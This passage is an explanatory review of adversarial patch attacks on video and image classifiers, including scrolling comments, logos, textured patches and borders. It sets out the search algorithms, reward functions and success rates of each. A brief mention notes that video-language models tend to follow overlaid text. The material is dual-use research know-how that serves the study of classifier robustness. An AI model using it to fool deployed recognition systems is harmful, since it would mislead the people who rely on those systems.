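# Adversarial patches in video classifiers: how position, size and appearance change the decision

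## What a patch attack on a video classifier is and how it is measured

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a short clip and outputs one label from a fixed list, usually the name of a human action such as surfing or playing billiards, along with a confidence score. An adversarial patch is a visible region, such as a block of colour, a line of text or a logo, that an attacker inserts into the clip to make that label wrong. Every pixel outside the patch keeps its original value. If the attack is well designed, a person watching still recognises the action and doesn't find the patch suspicious.

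Much of the evidence on adversarial patches in video comes from four papers. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) disguises patches as the viewer comments that scroll across the picture on some video sites. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses patches cut from other videos and does not need the classifier's confidence score. *LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) places recoloured logos near the corners of the frame, and *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extends this attack with a faster search. All four papers use published classifiers and public datasets.

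### The patched clip as an array

The classifier receives a clip as an array of numbers with four dimensions: T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour channels (three, for red, green and blue). Tang and colleagues mostly use 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, which makes 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 numbers. Call this array x. Jiang and colleagues write the patched clip in a form equivalent to

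$$x_{adv} = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot \delta$$

Here M is the mask, with one entry for each pixel of each frame, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, and a pixel from δ replaces it where the mask is 1. An attacker controls the patch only through M, which sets its position, size and the frames it appears in, and δ, which sets its colours and texture.

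To make their text patch semi-transparent, Chen and colleagues blend its colour with the video underneath, so the mask takes a value between roughly 0.5 and 1 where the text lies.

The clip in the formula is often much shorter than the video it comes from. Jiang and colleagues draw 16 consecutive frames at random from each video, or 32 in one of their settings. Sixteen frames last 0.64 seconds at 25 frames per second.

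### The classifiers and the datasets

The simplest way to classify a video is to label each frame separately and pool the results. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that such a model may be unable to distinguish opening a door from closing it. The classifiers in the patch literature all use the order of the frames in some way.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) describes C3D, whose filters span 3 × 3 pixels and three frames and slide over both space and time. I3D, by Carreira and Zisserman, starts from a network for still images, stretches its square filters into cubes, and pairs the result with a second network that takes optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. *Non-local Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the non-local network, in which the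 output at each position is a weighted sum over all positions in all frames, whereas an ordinary convolution sums over a small neighbourhood. The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN), from *Temporal Pyramid Network for Action Recognition* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), combines a hierarchy of features inside one network to recognise actions at different speeds. *Motion-driven Visual Tempo Learning for Video-based Action Recognition* (2022) specifies that these features come from different depths of the network.

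A patch influences the final label through different paths in these designs. In a non-local layer, a patch in the corner of the second frame directly affects the output for the centre of the fourteenth. In C3D, that influence has to spread outward layer by layer. The architecture alone is not enough to establish whether this explains any measured difference in how easily the networks fail.

The name "C3D" may refer to different networks in different results tables. Jiang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite a 2018 paper by Hara, Kataoka and Satoh for the network they call C3D, rather than the work of Tran and colleagues.

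Three datasets recur in studies of these attacks. UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 action classes, totaling about 27 hours, or about seven seconds per clip. HMDB-51 has 6,849 clips in 51 classes, taken from films and online video. Kinetics-400 has 400 classes with at least 400 clips each, and about 240,000 of its clips are for training. Each clip lasts about ten seconds and comes from a different YouTube video.

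The classifiers often mislabel clips from these datasets even without an attack. The I3D that Cao and colleagues trained correctly classifies 61.70% of UCF-101 and 47.92% of HMDB-51. For this reason, all four groups attack only clips that the classifier already labels correctly. Otherwise, more than a third of UCF-101 would count as successful attacks on I3D before any patch was added.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

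F(x) is the label that the classifier gives to clip x, and y is the correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the attacked clip, x_adv, gets any wrong label, so that F(x_adv) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if F(x_adv) = y_t, where y_t is one wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. On Kinetics-400, 399 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one does for a targeted attack. Jiang and colleagues accordingly allow 10,000 tries for an untargeted attack and 50,000 for a targeted one.

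How an attacker searches for a patch depends on what the attacker can get from the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the label toward an error. In the other two settings, which the papers group together as "black-box", the attacker can only query the classifier by submitting a clip and looking at the output.

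In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the classifier's label and its confidence score. If the score for "surfing" drops from 0.95 to 0.80 when the patch moves ten pixels to the left, the attacker learns that the move helped, even though the label has not changed. In a label-only attack, which the papers also call "decision-based", the attacker sees only "surfing" both times and learns almost nothing.

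Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a patch already large enough to fool the classifier and then shrinking it. Each query tests whether a smaller patch still works. Formally, they minimise the number of changed pixels on the condition that the label stays wrong. Score-based attacks instead push the score in the desired direction and limit the patch's size, either by fixing it beforehand or by subtracting a penalty for area.

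The boundary between these settings is less clear than the definitions suggest. Cao and colleagues state that their attacker can see only the top label and its score, but their targeted search needs more access than that. It uses the target label's score at every step, including the many steps when another label ranks first.

### Why a patch needs no limit on each pixel

Many attacks on classifiers alter every pixel of the input by an amount too small to notice. These attacks need a limit on the size of the change, called a norm bound. The ℓ∞ bound, for example, limits the largest change to any single value. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a surfing clip with a billiards clip, and the classifier would be correct to label it "billiards".

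A patch attack changes only a small area, but each pixel in that area may change by any amount, even from black to white. Chen and colleagues write that attackers modify pixels in a restricted region "without any limitations on the range of changes". Tang and colleagues argue that norm bounds are unnecessary because the region is already small. Jiang and colleagues express the same idea with the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed entries regardless of how much each one changes.

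This reasoning depends on how strictly the patch's area is limited. If the mask equals 1 everywhere, the formula above produces the swapped video, and a patch from a billiards clip that covers a large part of the picture goes some way toward the same result. So a success rate for patches means little unless we know how much of the picture they hide.

Attackers may still want to limit pixel changes to preserve a patch's appearance. Cao and colleagues finish their attack by adjusting pixels inside the logo, and they bound those adjustments so that it still looks like a logo. The bound applies only to changes made to the logo in this last step, so the logo can still differ from the video beneath it by any amount.

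### The measures

The fooling rate is the share of attacked videos on which the attack succeeds within its query limit. This limit affects the rate and varies widely. Cao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both set it at 300,000 queries, six times the highest limit Jiang and colleagues use. Both logo papers test their attacks on 100 videos per dataset, so each video accounts for one percentage point of the rate.

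The average number of queries measures an attack's efficiency, but papers define it differently. Jiang and colleagues average over all videos, while Cao and colleagues count the queries needed to succeed. Under either definition, an attack that rarely succeeds can have a low average. When Cao and colleagues compared targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, a watermark attack borrowed from still images averaged 824 queries, far fewer than any other attack in the comparison, but succeeded on only 2% of the videos.

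Occluded area is the share of all pixels in the clip that the patch covers, averaged over videos. For one clip and an opaque patch it is the mean of the mask:

$$A = \frac{1}{T H W}\sum_{t,i,j} M(t,i,j)$$

Cao and colleagues start from logos of 32 × 32 pixels and let the search shrink their width and height by up to a quarter, to 24 × 24. In a frame of 112 × 112, or 12,544 pixels, the full logo covers 1,024 pixels (8.2%) and the smallest covers 576 (4.6%). The averages they report for their logos, from 4.9% to 6.0%, are toward the small end of this range. Coverage also depends on frame size, and the same 32 × 32 logo would cover only 2.0% of a 224 × 224 frame.

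Occluded area is also averaged over time, so it can understate how much of the frame a patch covers when it is visible. A patch that appears in only half the frames covers twice its average occluded area in those frames. For example, a 32 × 32 logo that appears in 8 of 16 frames has an occluded area of 4.1%, less than that of a 24 × 24 logo that appears in every frame, even though it is the larger logo.

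The patch's total area doesn't show whether it hides the surfer or the sky, so Chen and colleagues also measure how much of the salient region it covers. This region is the part of the frame that people are expected to look at first, as predicted by a saliency model rather than measured with viewers.

The definition is also ambiguous, since it could mean either the share of the salient region that the patch hides or the share of the whole picture that is both salient and hidden. The reported figures fit the second reading better. When Chen and colleagues placed comments at random on UCF-101 clips for C3D, the comments covered 9.0% of the picture and the salient measure was 3.5%. On the first reading, the two numbers should be close, because random placement should hide roughly the same share of the salient region as of the rest of the picture.

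The last measure, temporal inconsistency, concerns flicker. Cao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues compute it by taking one frame, using optical flow to warp it into line with another, and measuring what fails to match:

$$E_{pair}(x_t, x_s) = \frac{1}{HWC}\, O_{t,s}\, \lVert x_t - \mathcal{W}(x_s)\rVert_1$$

$\mathcal{W}$ is the warp, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences between the two frames. O is an occlusion mask that leaves out pixels with no counterpart in the other frame because something moved in front of them; it is unrelated to the area under the patch. The measure compares each frame from the second onward twice, once with the previous frame and once with the first frame of the clip, then sums the two errors and averages over frames. The comparison with the previous frame picks up sudden flicker, and the one with the first frame picks up slow drift. Lower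 values mean a steadier picture. The watermarks, comments and logos that Cao and colleagues tested score between 3 and a little over 6, while rectangles of solid colour score between 26 and 275.

### Fixed, moving or intermittent

An attacker picks one position for the patch in a photograph, but can pick a different one for each frame of a video. A 32 × 32 logo fits into a 112 × 112 frame in 81 × 81 = 6,561 positions. If the position can change in each of 16 frames, there are 6,561^16, or about 10^61, possible arrangements. An attacker can query the classifier on only a tiny fraction of these, so published attacks narrow the choice in different ways.

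The logo attacks use one position for the whole clip. Tang and colleagues say they do this for stability and to save queries, but concede that a still logo may become more noticeable when the scene around it moves. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, comments move one pixel to the left with each frame, so the starting point determines the whole path. Jiang and colleagues use a separate rectangle and an on-off switch for each frame, which gives 65,536 possible on-off patterns for 16 frames. Their search also favours patches that overlap from one frame to the next.

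The two groups disagree about whether leaving a patch out of some frames makes it harder to notice. Chen and colleagues argue that adjacent frames are so similar that an intermittent patch would be easier to notice, so they patch every frame despite the extra computation. Jiang and colleagues hold that sparse patches are harder to notice, and they count patching fewer frames as a gain. Which view looks right depends on the measure. Leaving the patch out of a frame always lowers the occluded area, but an intermittent patch should raise temporal inconsistency, because when it reappears, the previous frame, once warped to align with the current one, has no matching patch. Jiang and colleagues report area and several image similarity scores, but not temporal inconsistency.

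## Earlier attacks: patches on single images and borders around video frames

Most of the search methods in the video papers come from work on photographs, and so does the watermark attack that Cao and colleagues compared with their logo attack. An attacker working on a photograph doesn't have to make the patch match across frames.

### Rectangles placed by random sampling

*Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) measures robustness rather than proposing an attack. It tests how classifiers cope with changes that leave the correct label intact, such as a distortion or an object in the way. One test covers a photograph of a face with three rectangles of zeroed pixels. Two opposite corners define each rectangle, so twelve numbers describe the whole occlusion.

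Most random placements of small rectangles have little effect. The test therefore uses the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends most of its time at placements where the following quantity is large:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \bigl(1 - p(y \mid x_\theta)\bigr)\, e^{-O(\theta)/\sigma^2}$$

Here θ is the list of twelve numbers, x_θ is the covered photograph, p is the classifier's probability for the correct person y, and O is the number of covered pixels. Each step shifts the corners by small random amounts. The walk accepts any shift that raises π, and accepts one that lowers π with probability equal to the new value divided by the old. Suppose a shift raises the probability of the correct person from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves the covered area unchanged. The first factor falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so π halves and the walk accepts the shift half the time. Accepting some bad shifts lets the walk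 leave a placement that no small shift improves.

After 1,000 steps, small boxes were enough to make the classifier label Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn, and in many cases a box on the nose changed the label. Fawzi and Frossard give examples but no success rate. The penalty on area is very weak as printed. With their σ of 2,000, covering another 1,000 pixels lowers the second factor by only 0.025%.

### Why plain colours fail at targeted attacks

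Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, used this sampling method as their baseline on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. Their own attack replaces the random walk with a policy network, a neural network that outputs probabilities for each choice of position, size or look. It picks the corners of three rectangles one coordinate at a time, submits the result to the classifier and receives a reward:

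$$r = \ln(1 - p_y) - A/\sigma^2 \quad\text{(untargeted)}, \qquad r = \ln p_t - A/\sigma^2 \quad\text{(targeted)}$$

A is the covered area, and p_y and p_t are the classifier's probabilities for the correct label and the target label. Training makes choices with high rewards more likely.

Plain rectangles work well for untargeted attacks. Both search methods cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 72.8% to below 1%. Sampled grey rectangles covered 18.1% of the picture on average, while those from the policy network covered 6.6%, or 5.4% when the network also set their colours.

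In targeted attacks, plain rectangles usually fail. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain patch can remove evidence for the correct label but adds none for the target. To add evidence for the target, they built a dictionary of 30 textures for each class. They ran training photographs through VGG19, another image classifier, and masked out regions that mattered little to the label. They then computed Gram matrices from the remaining regions. These matrices record which of the network's features occur together, but not where. They grouped each class's matrices into 30 clusters and, for each cluster, adjusted random noise until its Gram matrices matched the cluster's centre. The resulting image has, for example, a lionfish's texture but not its outline.

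The textured attack adds square patches of a fixed size one at a time until it succeeds or reaches a limit. For each square, a policy network chooses a position in the image, a texture and the part of the texture to cut out. The table gives the targeted results on ResNet-50, with a limit of 50,000 queries and up to ten textured squares, each covering 4% of the image.

| Patch | Search | Images given the target label | Occluded area | Average queries |
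|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | Sampling | 24.8% | 69.6% | 50,000 |
| Plain colour | Policy network | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Texture | Sampling | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |
| Texture | Policy network | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |

Texture accounts for nearly all the difference in success between the attacks. The older sampling method succeeds as often as the policy network when it can use the texture dictionary, though it needs two thirds more queries. Patches without texture fail three times in four even when they cover 70% of the image.

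Yang and colleagues tested whether the attack works because ResNet-50 relies too heavily on texture. They repeated it on a network trained with randomly altered textures, which should push it to rely on shape. The attack reached the target label on all 1,000 images, with about the same occluded area as before.

### Watermarks with a fixed appearance

A patch made of lionfish texture looks strange in most photographs. Jia and Cao (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, instead used university logos, conference logos and short texts, and searched only for their position and transparency. If H is the photograph and W the watermark, each pixel under the mark becomes

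$$G = \frac{\alpha W + (255 - \alpha)H}{255}$$

α ranges from 100 to 200, so the watermark contributes between 39% and 78% of the colour. With the size fixed, the search only has to find two coordinates and α.

Basin hopping searches for values that minimise the classifier's probability for the correct label. It runs a local search to a nearby minimum, jumps a random distance, searches again and keeps the new minimum if it is no higher than the old one. Jia and Cao found that a single run often gets stuck. Their version keeps a population of starting points and improves each with a few hops. It then forms a new candidate by taking each of the three numbers from the improved solution with 90% probability, and from the old solution otherwise. The candidate replaces the old solution only if the probability of the correct label doesn't rise.

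On average over five ImageNet classifiers, attacks with university logos succeeded 97% of the time when the logos covered up to 4/9 of the picture and 69% when they covered 1/16. With ordinary basin hopping, the rates were 96% and 61%. The better search helped more with the small logos, which suggests that finding the right position matters more as the patch shrinks.

Another experiment on face recognition allowed watermarks only in strips on either side of the face. Logos a quarter as wide as the picture still succeeded 62% to 63% of the time. Halving their width and height, which removes three quarters of their area, lowered the success rate to 53% to 54%. Jia and Cao also show successful attacks with television logos in the upper right corner, but give no success rate for them.

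All these attacks are untargeted. A university logo contains little that would steer a classifier toward a specific wrong label, which fits the 2% that Cao and colleagues measured on video.

### Random search over pixels and position

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) dropped both the texture dictionary and the policy network. The attack starts with a patch of randomly placed coloured squares. At each step it changes either the patch's position or its content, submits the result to the classifier and keeps the change only if the loss falls. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

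The search picks each new patch position from a square window around the current one, and this window shrinks over time. To change the patch's content, the search recolours a smaller square inside it. These squares also shrink, and the last steps change only one colour channel at a time.

Each attack in the experiments placed a single patch on a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph. With a 20 × 20 pixel patch (0.8% of the picture), random search succeeded in 87.8% of untargeted attacks on a VGG network and 79.5% on a ResNet. Targeted attacks with a 40 × 40 pixel patch (3.2% of the picture) succeeded 72.7% of the time on the VGG network and 55.6% on the ResNet.

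Croce and colleagues ran the texture attack from *PatchAttack* under the same limits, and its targeted success fell to 5.1% and 6.0%. The near-perfect success reported above therefore depended on having room for several patches. When the patch area is small, choosing every pixel freely works better than using a dictionary of natural textures, but the resulting patch is a block of bright coloured squares that does not look like a logo.

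Position can also matter less if the patch is larger. The same group designed patches of 50 × 50 pixels, 5% of the picture, to work at random positions in photographs it had not used to make them. The VGG network gave these photographs the chosen target label about 71% of the time.

### How much does a better position gain?

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, measured the effect of position more directly. Theirs is a white-box attack, so gradients show how to improve every pixel of the patch at once. Position has no such gradient, because the patch moves in whole pixels. Their attack therefore alternates between the two:

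1. Change each pixel of the patch by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and clip the result to valid colours.
2. Shift the patch two pixels up, down, left and right in turn, and compute the loss at each new position.
3. Move to the position with the highest loss if it exceeds the current loss. Otherwise, leave the patch where it is.

The patch cannot enter the central 10 × 10 pixels of the 32 × 32 picture, where the object usually is. If the best shift would take it there, the patch does not move, even if another shift would also have raised the loss. The published pseudocode calculates the "current loss" before the pixel update in step 1, so some of the apparent gain from a move may come from that update.

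Testing four directions means running the picture through the network five times per step instead of once. A version that tests only one random direction needs two runs.

The table shows the percentage of test pictures that the classifier gets wrong under attack, including the few it also gets wrong without an attack. The patch is 8 × 8 pixels and covers 6.25% of the picture. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. The "patch-trained" networks had adversarial patches at random positions in their training data.

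| Dataset and network | Fixed position | Random position | Optimised, one direction | Optimised, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ordinary | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| GTSRB, patch-trained | 3.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, patch-trained | 51.0% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

Optimising the position beats choosing it at random by at most 5.1 points in this table, but the random attack is already a crude search over positions. It gets 33 attempts per picture, each at a new position, and counts as successful if any of them works. The fixed patch always sits near the top left corner, so its 33 attempts can vary only its content.

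Optimising the patch's position helps more when the attack has fewer attempts. Rao and colleagues also ran a short attack with three attempts of 50 steps each. Against the patch-trained CIFAR-10 network, random positions gave an error of 16.8% and four-direction optimisation gave 25.7%. That is a gain of 8.9 points, compared with 2.4 when the attack had more attempts. Both versions took the same number of steps, so the optimised attack used more computation.

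On CIFAR-10, the patch fools the ordinary network from any position. Position matters when the classifier is harder to fool, or when the patch is allowed in places that have little influence on the label. The top left corner of a traffic sign image seems to be one such place.

A larger patch can also be placed in fewer positions. On GTSRB, the error rose with patch size but dipped slightly at 11 × 11 pixels. The permitted border is exactly 11 pixels wide, so a patch of this size can move along it but not toward or away from the centre. Rao and colleagues suggest that this restriction caused the dip.

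### Choosing position and content together

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, object to optimising a patch's position and content alternately. They argue that a pattern optimised for one place works mainly near that place, so the patch soon can't move far.

They studied this on 1,000 photographs of faces. When they fixed the position and optimised the pattern, the patch tended to resemble the features around it. For example, a patch near the eye came to look like a differently shaped eye. They then fixed the pattern and tried every permitted position. The successful positions clustered around the original one, and the score for the target identity fell as the patch moved away.

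This evidence comes only from faces, where an eye always has roughly the same surroundings, so position and content may depend on each other more or less closely in a clip of someone surfing. *Sparse-RS* also alternates and still does well, perhaps because it tries distant positions early, before the pattern has adapted to its surroundings.

Wei and colleagues choose the patch's position and pattern together. They compute the pattern from the gradients of surrogates, which are other face recognition models they have full access to, instead of searching over individual pixels. A policy network picks the patch's position, the weight of each surrogate and the size of the gradient steps. It bases all these choices on one feature map of the face, and positions over the eyes, nose and mouth have a probability of zero. The model under attack then returns a score for the finished patch, which is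 used to train the policy network.

With three surrogates, untargeted attacks on FaceNet, a published face recognition model, succeeded 96.65% of the time, and successful attacks needed 11 queries on average. Untargeted attacks on three other published models succeeded 62.5% to 72.9% of the time. Targeted attacks on the four models succeeded 40.1% to 72.8% of the time.

The low query counts are not comparable with the thousands in *Sparse-RS*, because much of the attack is developed on the surrogates before the first query. The choice of surrogates matters a great deal. Untargeted success against the ArcFace34 model was 72.9% with three surrogates, but only 13.2% with FaceNet alone.

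### A border that leaves the picture whole

The patches described so far all cover part of the picture. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) instead adds a thin border around the picture, and tests it on both photographs and video. A border W pixels wide enlarges a 112 × 112 pixel frame to (112 + 2W) × (112 + 2W), with the original intact in the middle.

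This white-box attack produces one border for all videos. Training starts with a border of random colours and adds it to every frame of a batch of UCF-101 clips. It then uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the colours so that the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct labels. After 60 passes through the training clips, the border can be used on new clips without further training.

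The attack targeted a three-dimensional version of ResNeXt-101, a deep convolutional network, which takes 16 frames at a time. Its accuracy on UCF-101 was 85.95% without a border. A trained border one pixel wide lowered this to 65.77%, and widths of two, three and four pixels lowered it to 22.12%, 9.45% and 2.05%. The four-pixel border changed at least 97.6% of the labels that had been correct.

A four-pixel black border left accuracy at 84.59%, and one of random noise left it at 79.74%, so the damage comes from the trained pattern. The frames are so small that a four-pixel border makes up 12.9% of the enlarged picture.

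The same method worked better on photographs. A two-pixel border covering 3.5% of the image left ResNet-50 with 0.44% accuracy on ImageNet, while a border covering 6.8% of the frame left the video classifier with 22.12%. The networks and datasets differ, so this doesn't show that video itself makes the attack harder.

The original method leaves the picture unaltered but needs a classifier that accepts larger inputs. For classifiers that don't, Żołna and colleagues tried three alternatives on ImageNet. Shrinking the picture to make room for a four-pixel border left accuracy at 0.1%, the same as the original method. Laying the border over the picture's edge left it at 0.12%. Adding the border and then shrinking everything left it at 1.19%, because resizing blends the border's pixels with their neighbours. With a one-pixel border, this last method left accuracy at 56.12%, compared with 10.53%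 for the original.

### From one picture to every frame

Copying one patch into every frame keeps the search as small as in an image attack. A watermark, for example, still needs only two coordinates and a transparency value. Choosing these separately for each of 16 frames raises the count from 3 values to 48, and doing the same for the colours of a 20 × 20 patch raises it from 1,200 to 19,200. The classifier still returns one result for the whole clip, so the attacker can't tell directly from a query which frame's patch helped. Each query also takes more computation than in an image attack, because the network has to process 16 frames.

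A patch copied to every frame doesn't flicker, which is why Żołna and colleagues use the same border throughout a video. The effect of a copied patch also depends little on which 16 frames the classifier draws from a longer video. Patches chosen frame by frame may stop working if the classifier draws a different set.

A patch that covers nothing important in one frame may cover something important in the next. Rao and colleagues keep their patch out of the centre, and Wei and colleagues keep theirs off the eyes, nose and mouth. Both rules rely on the important part having one location, as it does in a single image. In a video, a surfer can move behind a patch that covered only sky when the clip began. The attacker then has to move the patch, which adds motion to the video, or find a place that stays unimportant for the whole clip. A border avoids this problem because it lies outside the picture.

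Texture may also be less useful in video. The dictionary in *PatchAttack* works because the appearance of a lionfish is evidence for the class "lionfish". A still texture might be enough to suggest billiards, where the table reveals the action, but a targeted attack toward "closing a door" would probably need a patch whose content changes over time. Patches cut from other videos, such as those of Jiang and colleagues, can contain that movement.

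## Scrolling comments used as patches

Cao and colleagues call the scrolling-comment attack by Chen and colleagues the first patch attack on video classifiers. The attack is score-based and untargeted, and it searches only over each comment's starting position and opacity. The wording, colour and size of the text stay fixed, so the results measure fairly directly how much position matters.

### From a caption to a moving comment

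The text of the comments comes from an image captioning model, a network trained to describe photographs in a sentence. The model takes the first frame of the clip and outputs a description such as "a man riding a wave", so different clips get different comments. The published pseudocode uses a single caption per clip, so all the comments on a clip repeat the same sentence. The final version of the attack uses four comments.

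For comment i, the search chooses an opacity α_i and a starting position in the first frame, with horizontal coordinate u_i and vertical coordinate v_i. The comment then scrolls left by only 15 pixels over a 16-frame clip, while its vertical position and opacity stay the same.

A comment can start partly or entirely outside the picture. If w is the width of the comment and W the width of the frame, its starting position u can take any value from −w to W. At u = W, the comment starts just beyond the right edge, and only 15 columns of its pixels have entered by the last frame. At u = −w, it is already past the left edge and never appears, so the search can in effect use fewer than four comments.

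The caption describes what is in the picture, so its meaning doesn't support a wrong label. The classifiers in these experiments learned only to output action labels and probably respond to the text as a pattern of strokes. Newer video-language models, which answer questions about a clip in words, do respond to meaning. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that such models tend to follow overlaid text even when it contradicts the scene.

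### Blending the text with the video

The comments blend with the video by the same formula as Jia and Cao's watermarks, with the comment's colour p in place of the watermark, x as the original pixel, and α ranging from 127 to 255. For example, if white text with the value 255 covers a dark pixel with the value 60 in one colour channel, the result at α = 127 is (127 × 255 + 128 × 60)/255 ≈ 157. At α = 204 it is 216, and at α = 255 it is 255, so the text hides the pixel completely. Chen and colleagues call α the comment's transparency, but a higher α makes the comment more opaque.

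White text also changes dark areas more than bright ones, since each pixel shifts by α(p − x)/255. At α = 127, the dark pixel rises by 97, while a bright sky pixel of value 230 rises by only 12. A comment's position therefore affects both what it hides and how strongly it contrasts with the video.

### How the policy network chooses an arrangement

Four comments require twelve choices, because each needs a horizontal position, a vertical position and a value of α. In a frame of 112 × 112 pixels, a comment 100 pixels wide and 9 pixels high has 213 possible horizontal positions, 104 vertical positions and 129 values of α, which gives about 2.9 million settings. Four such comments have about 7 × 10^25 combinations of settings.

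The attack searches this space with a policy network of the kind used in *PatchAttack*. It consists of an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and a final layer that turns the memory into probabilities. One complete arrangement of m comments takes 3m steps:

1. The LSTM receives the number 0 as a starting signal and updates its memory, a list of 30 numbers.
2. The final layer turns this memory into a probability for each possible value of u₁.
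3. The attacker's program draws one value at random according to these probabilities.
4. The drawn value becomes the LSTM's next input, which leads to probabilities for v₁, then for α₁, then for u₂, and so on up to α_m.

The memory retains earlier choices, so the position of the second comment can depend on that of the first. Multiplying the probabilities of all the drawn values gives P, the probability of the whole arrangement.

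The policy network's only inputs are its own earlier choices, not the video, so it learns about a clip only from the rewards for the arrangements it tries on that clip. The attack trains the network separately for each clip.

The classifier provides no gradients, so the REINFORCE algorithm computes them only through the policy network, which the attacker owns. If r(a) is the reward for arrangement a, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy network's parameters is

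$$\nabla \sum_a P(a)\, r(a) = \sum_a P(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log P(a)$$

The equality holds because the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P. The right-hand side is an average over arrangements drawn from the policy, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} r_n \nabla \log P_n, \qquad B = 500$$

In each round, the attacker samples 500 arrangements, renders each on a copy of the clip, submits the patched clips to the classifier and updates the policy network once. Cao and colleagues use the same update for their logos, with log P written as a sum over the individual choices.

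All the rewards in the comment attack are zero or negative, so the update lowers the probability of every arrangement in the batch, and lowers it most for the worst ones. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the better arrangements gain the probability that the worst ones lose. Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline from the rewards, so above-average arrangements get positive values. The update that Chen and colleagues print has no baseline.

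The rounds continue until a batch contains an arrangement that fools the classifier and has no overlapping comments, or until the attack reaches its query limit. If several arrangements in the batch qualify, the attacker keeps the one that covers the least of the salient region.

### The reward and the rule against overlap

The reward starts with the same term as the untargeted reward of Yang and colleagues, but penalises overlap between comments instead of area:

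$$r = \log(1-p) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{IoU}$$

Here p is the classifier's probability for the correct label, not the text colour as before. IoU (intersection over union) is the area the comments share divided by the total area they cover. The weight λ is 0.001 in the final version.

Because the reward is logarithmic, a given drop in p raises it most when p is close to 1. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the reward by 2.3, as much as lowering it from 0.90 to zero. A policy can therefore learn from arrangements that only slightly reduce the classifier's confidence.

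The penalty for overlap is tiny by comparison. Suppose one arrangement has no overlap and leaves p at 0.90, so its reward is log 0.10 = −2.303. Another lowers p to 0.60, but two of its comments, each covering 240 pixels, share 80 of them. Together they cover 400 pixels, so the IoU is 80/400 = 0.2 and the reward is log 0.40 − 0.001 × 0.2 = −0.9165. The second arrangement has a much higher reward even though the attack could never accept it. The overlap lowers its reward by less than a rise in p from 0.6000 to 0.6001 would.

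The comments stay apart because a rule rejects every overlapping arrangement, as a test of different weights for the overlap penalty confirms. Chen and colleagues varied this weight, λ, from 0.00001 to 0.1 on 101 clips from UCF-101, one per class, with C3D as the classifier. The fooling rate stayed between 76.2% and 80.2%, a difference of four clips, and the occluded area between 7.5% and 7.8%. With the smallest weight, the penalty for complete overlap is only 0.00001, yet the attack still succeeded on 79.2% of the clips.

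The weak penalty may also waste queries. If one part of the picture is especially sensitive, the rewards lead the policy to place several comments there, and the rule then rejects those arrangements.

### Number, size and typeface

Adding comments helps up to a point. The same group of 101 clips gave these results for C3D:

| Number of comments | Fooling rate | Occluded area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
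| 2 | 68.3% | 4.1% | 9,084 |
| 3 | 72.3% | 5.5% | 8,089 |
| 4 | 79.2% | 7.3% | 7,005 |
| 5 | 79.2% | 8.9% | 7,292 |
| 6 | 73.3% | 10.0% | 8,233 |

More comments cover more of the picture, which gives the attack more influence over the label. They also leave less room to place the comments without overlap, and Chen and colleagues attribute the fall at six comments to this. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the comments are 8 pixels high and long enough to share some columns, in a frame 112 pixels high, two comments at random heights don't overlap 85% of the time. This drops to 35% for four comments and 5% for six. The real odds are somewhat better because short comments can sit side by side.

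Larger text produces a similar but weaker pattern. As the font size grew from 7 to 11, the fooling rate rose from 78.2% to 82.1% and the occluded area from 7.1% to 9.2%. At size 13, the rate dropped to 76.2%, with 10.6% of the picture covered. The rise amounts to four clips and the drop to six, so the font size test alone would be weak evidence. For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues chose four comments at size 9, which cover less of the picture but have a slightly lower fooling rate.

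The typeface mattered more than its size. Three ordinary typefaces from the DejaVu family succeeded on 76.2% to 80.2% of the clips, and the serif version did best. Two condensed typefaces succeeded on only 69.3% and 67.3%, although they covered about 9% of the picture, compared with about 7.5% for the others. A condensed typeface changes both the shape of the strokes and the length of the comment, so the test can't show which made the difference.

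### Learned against random placement

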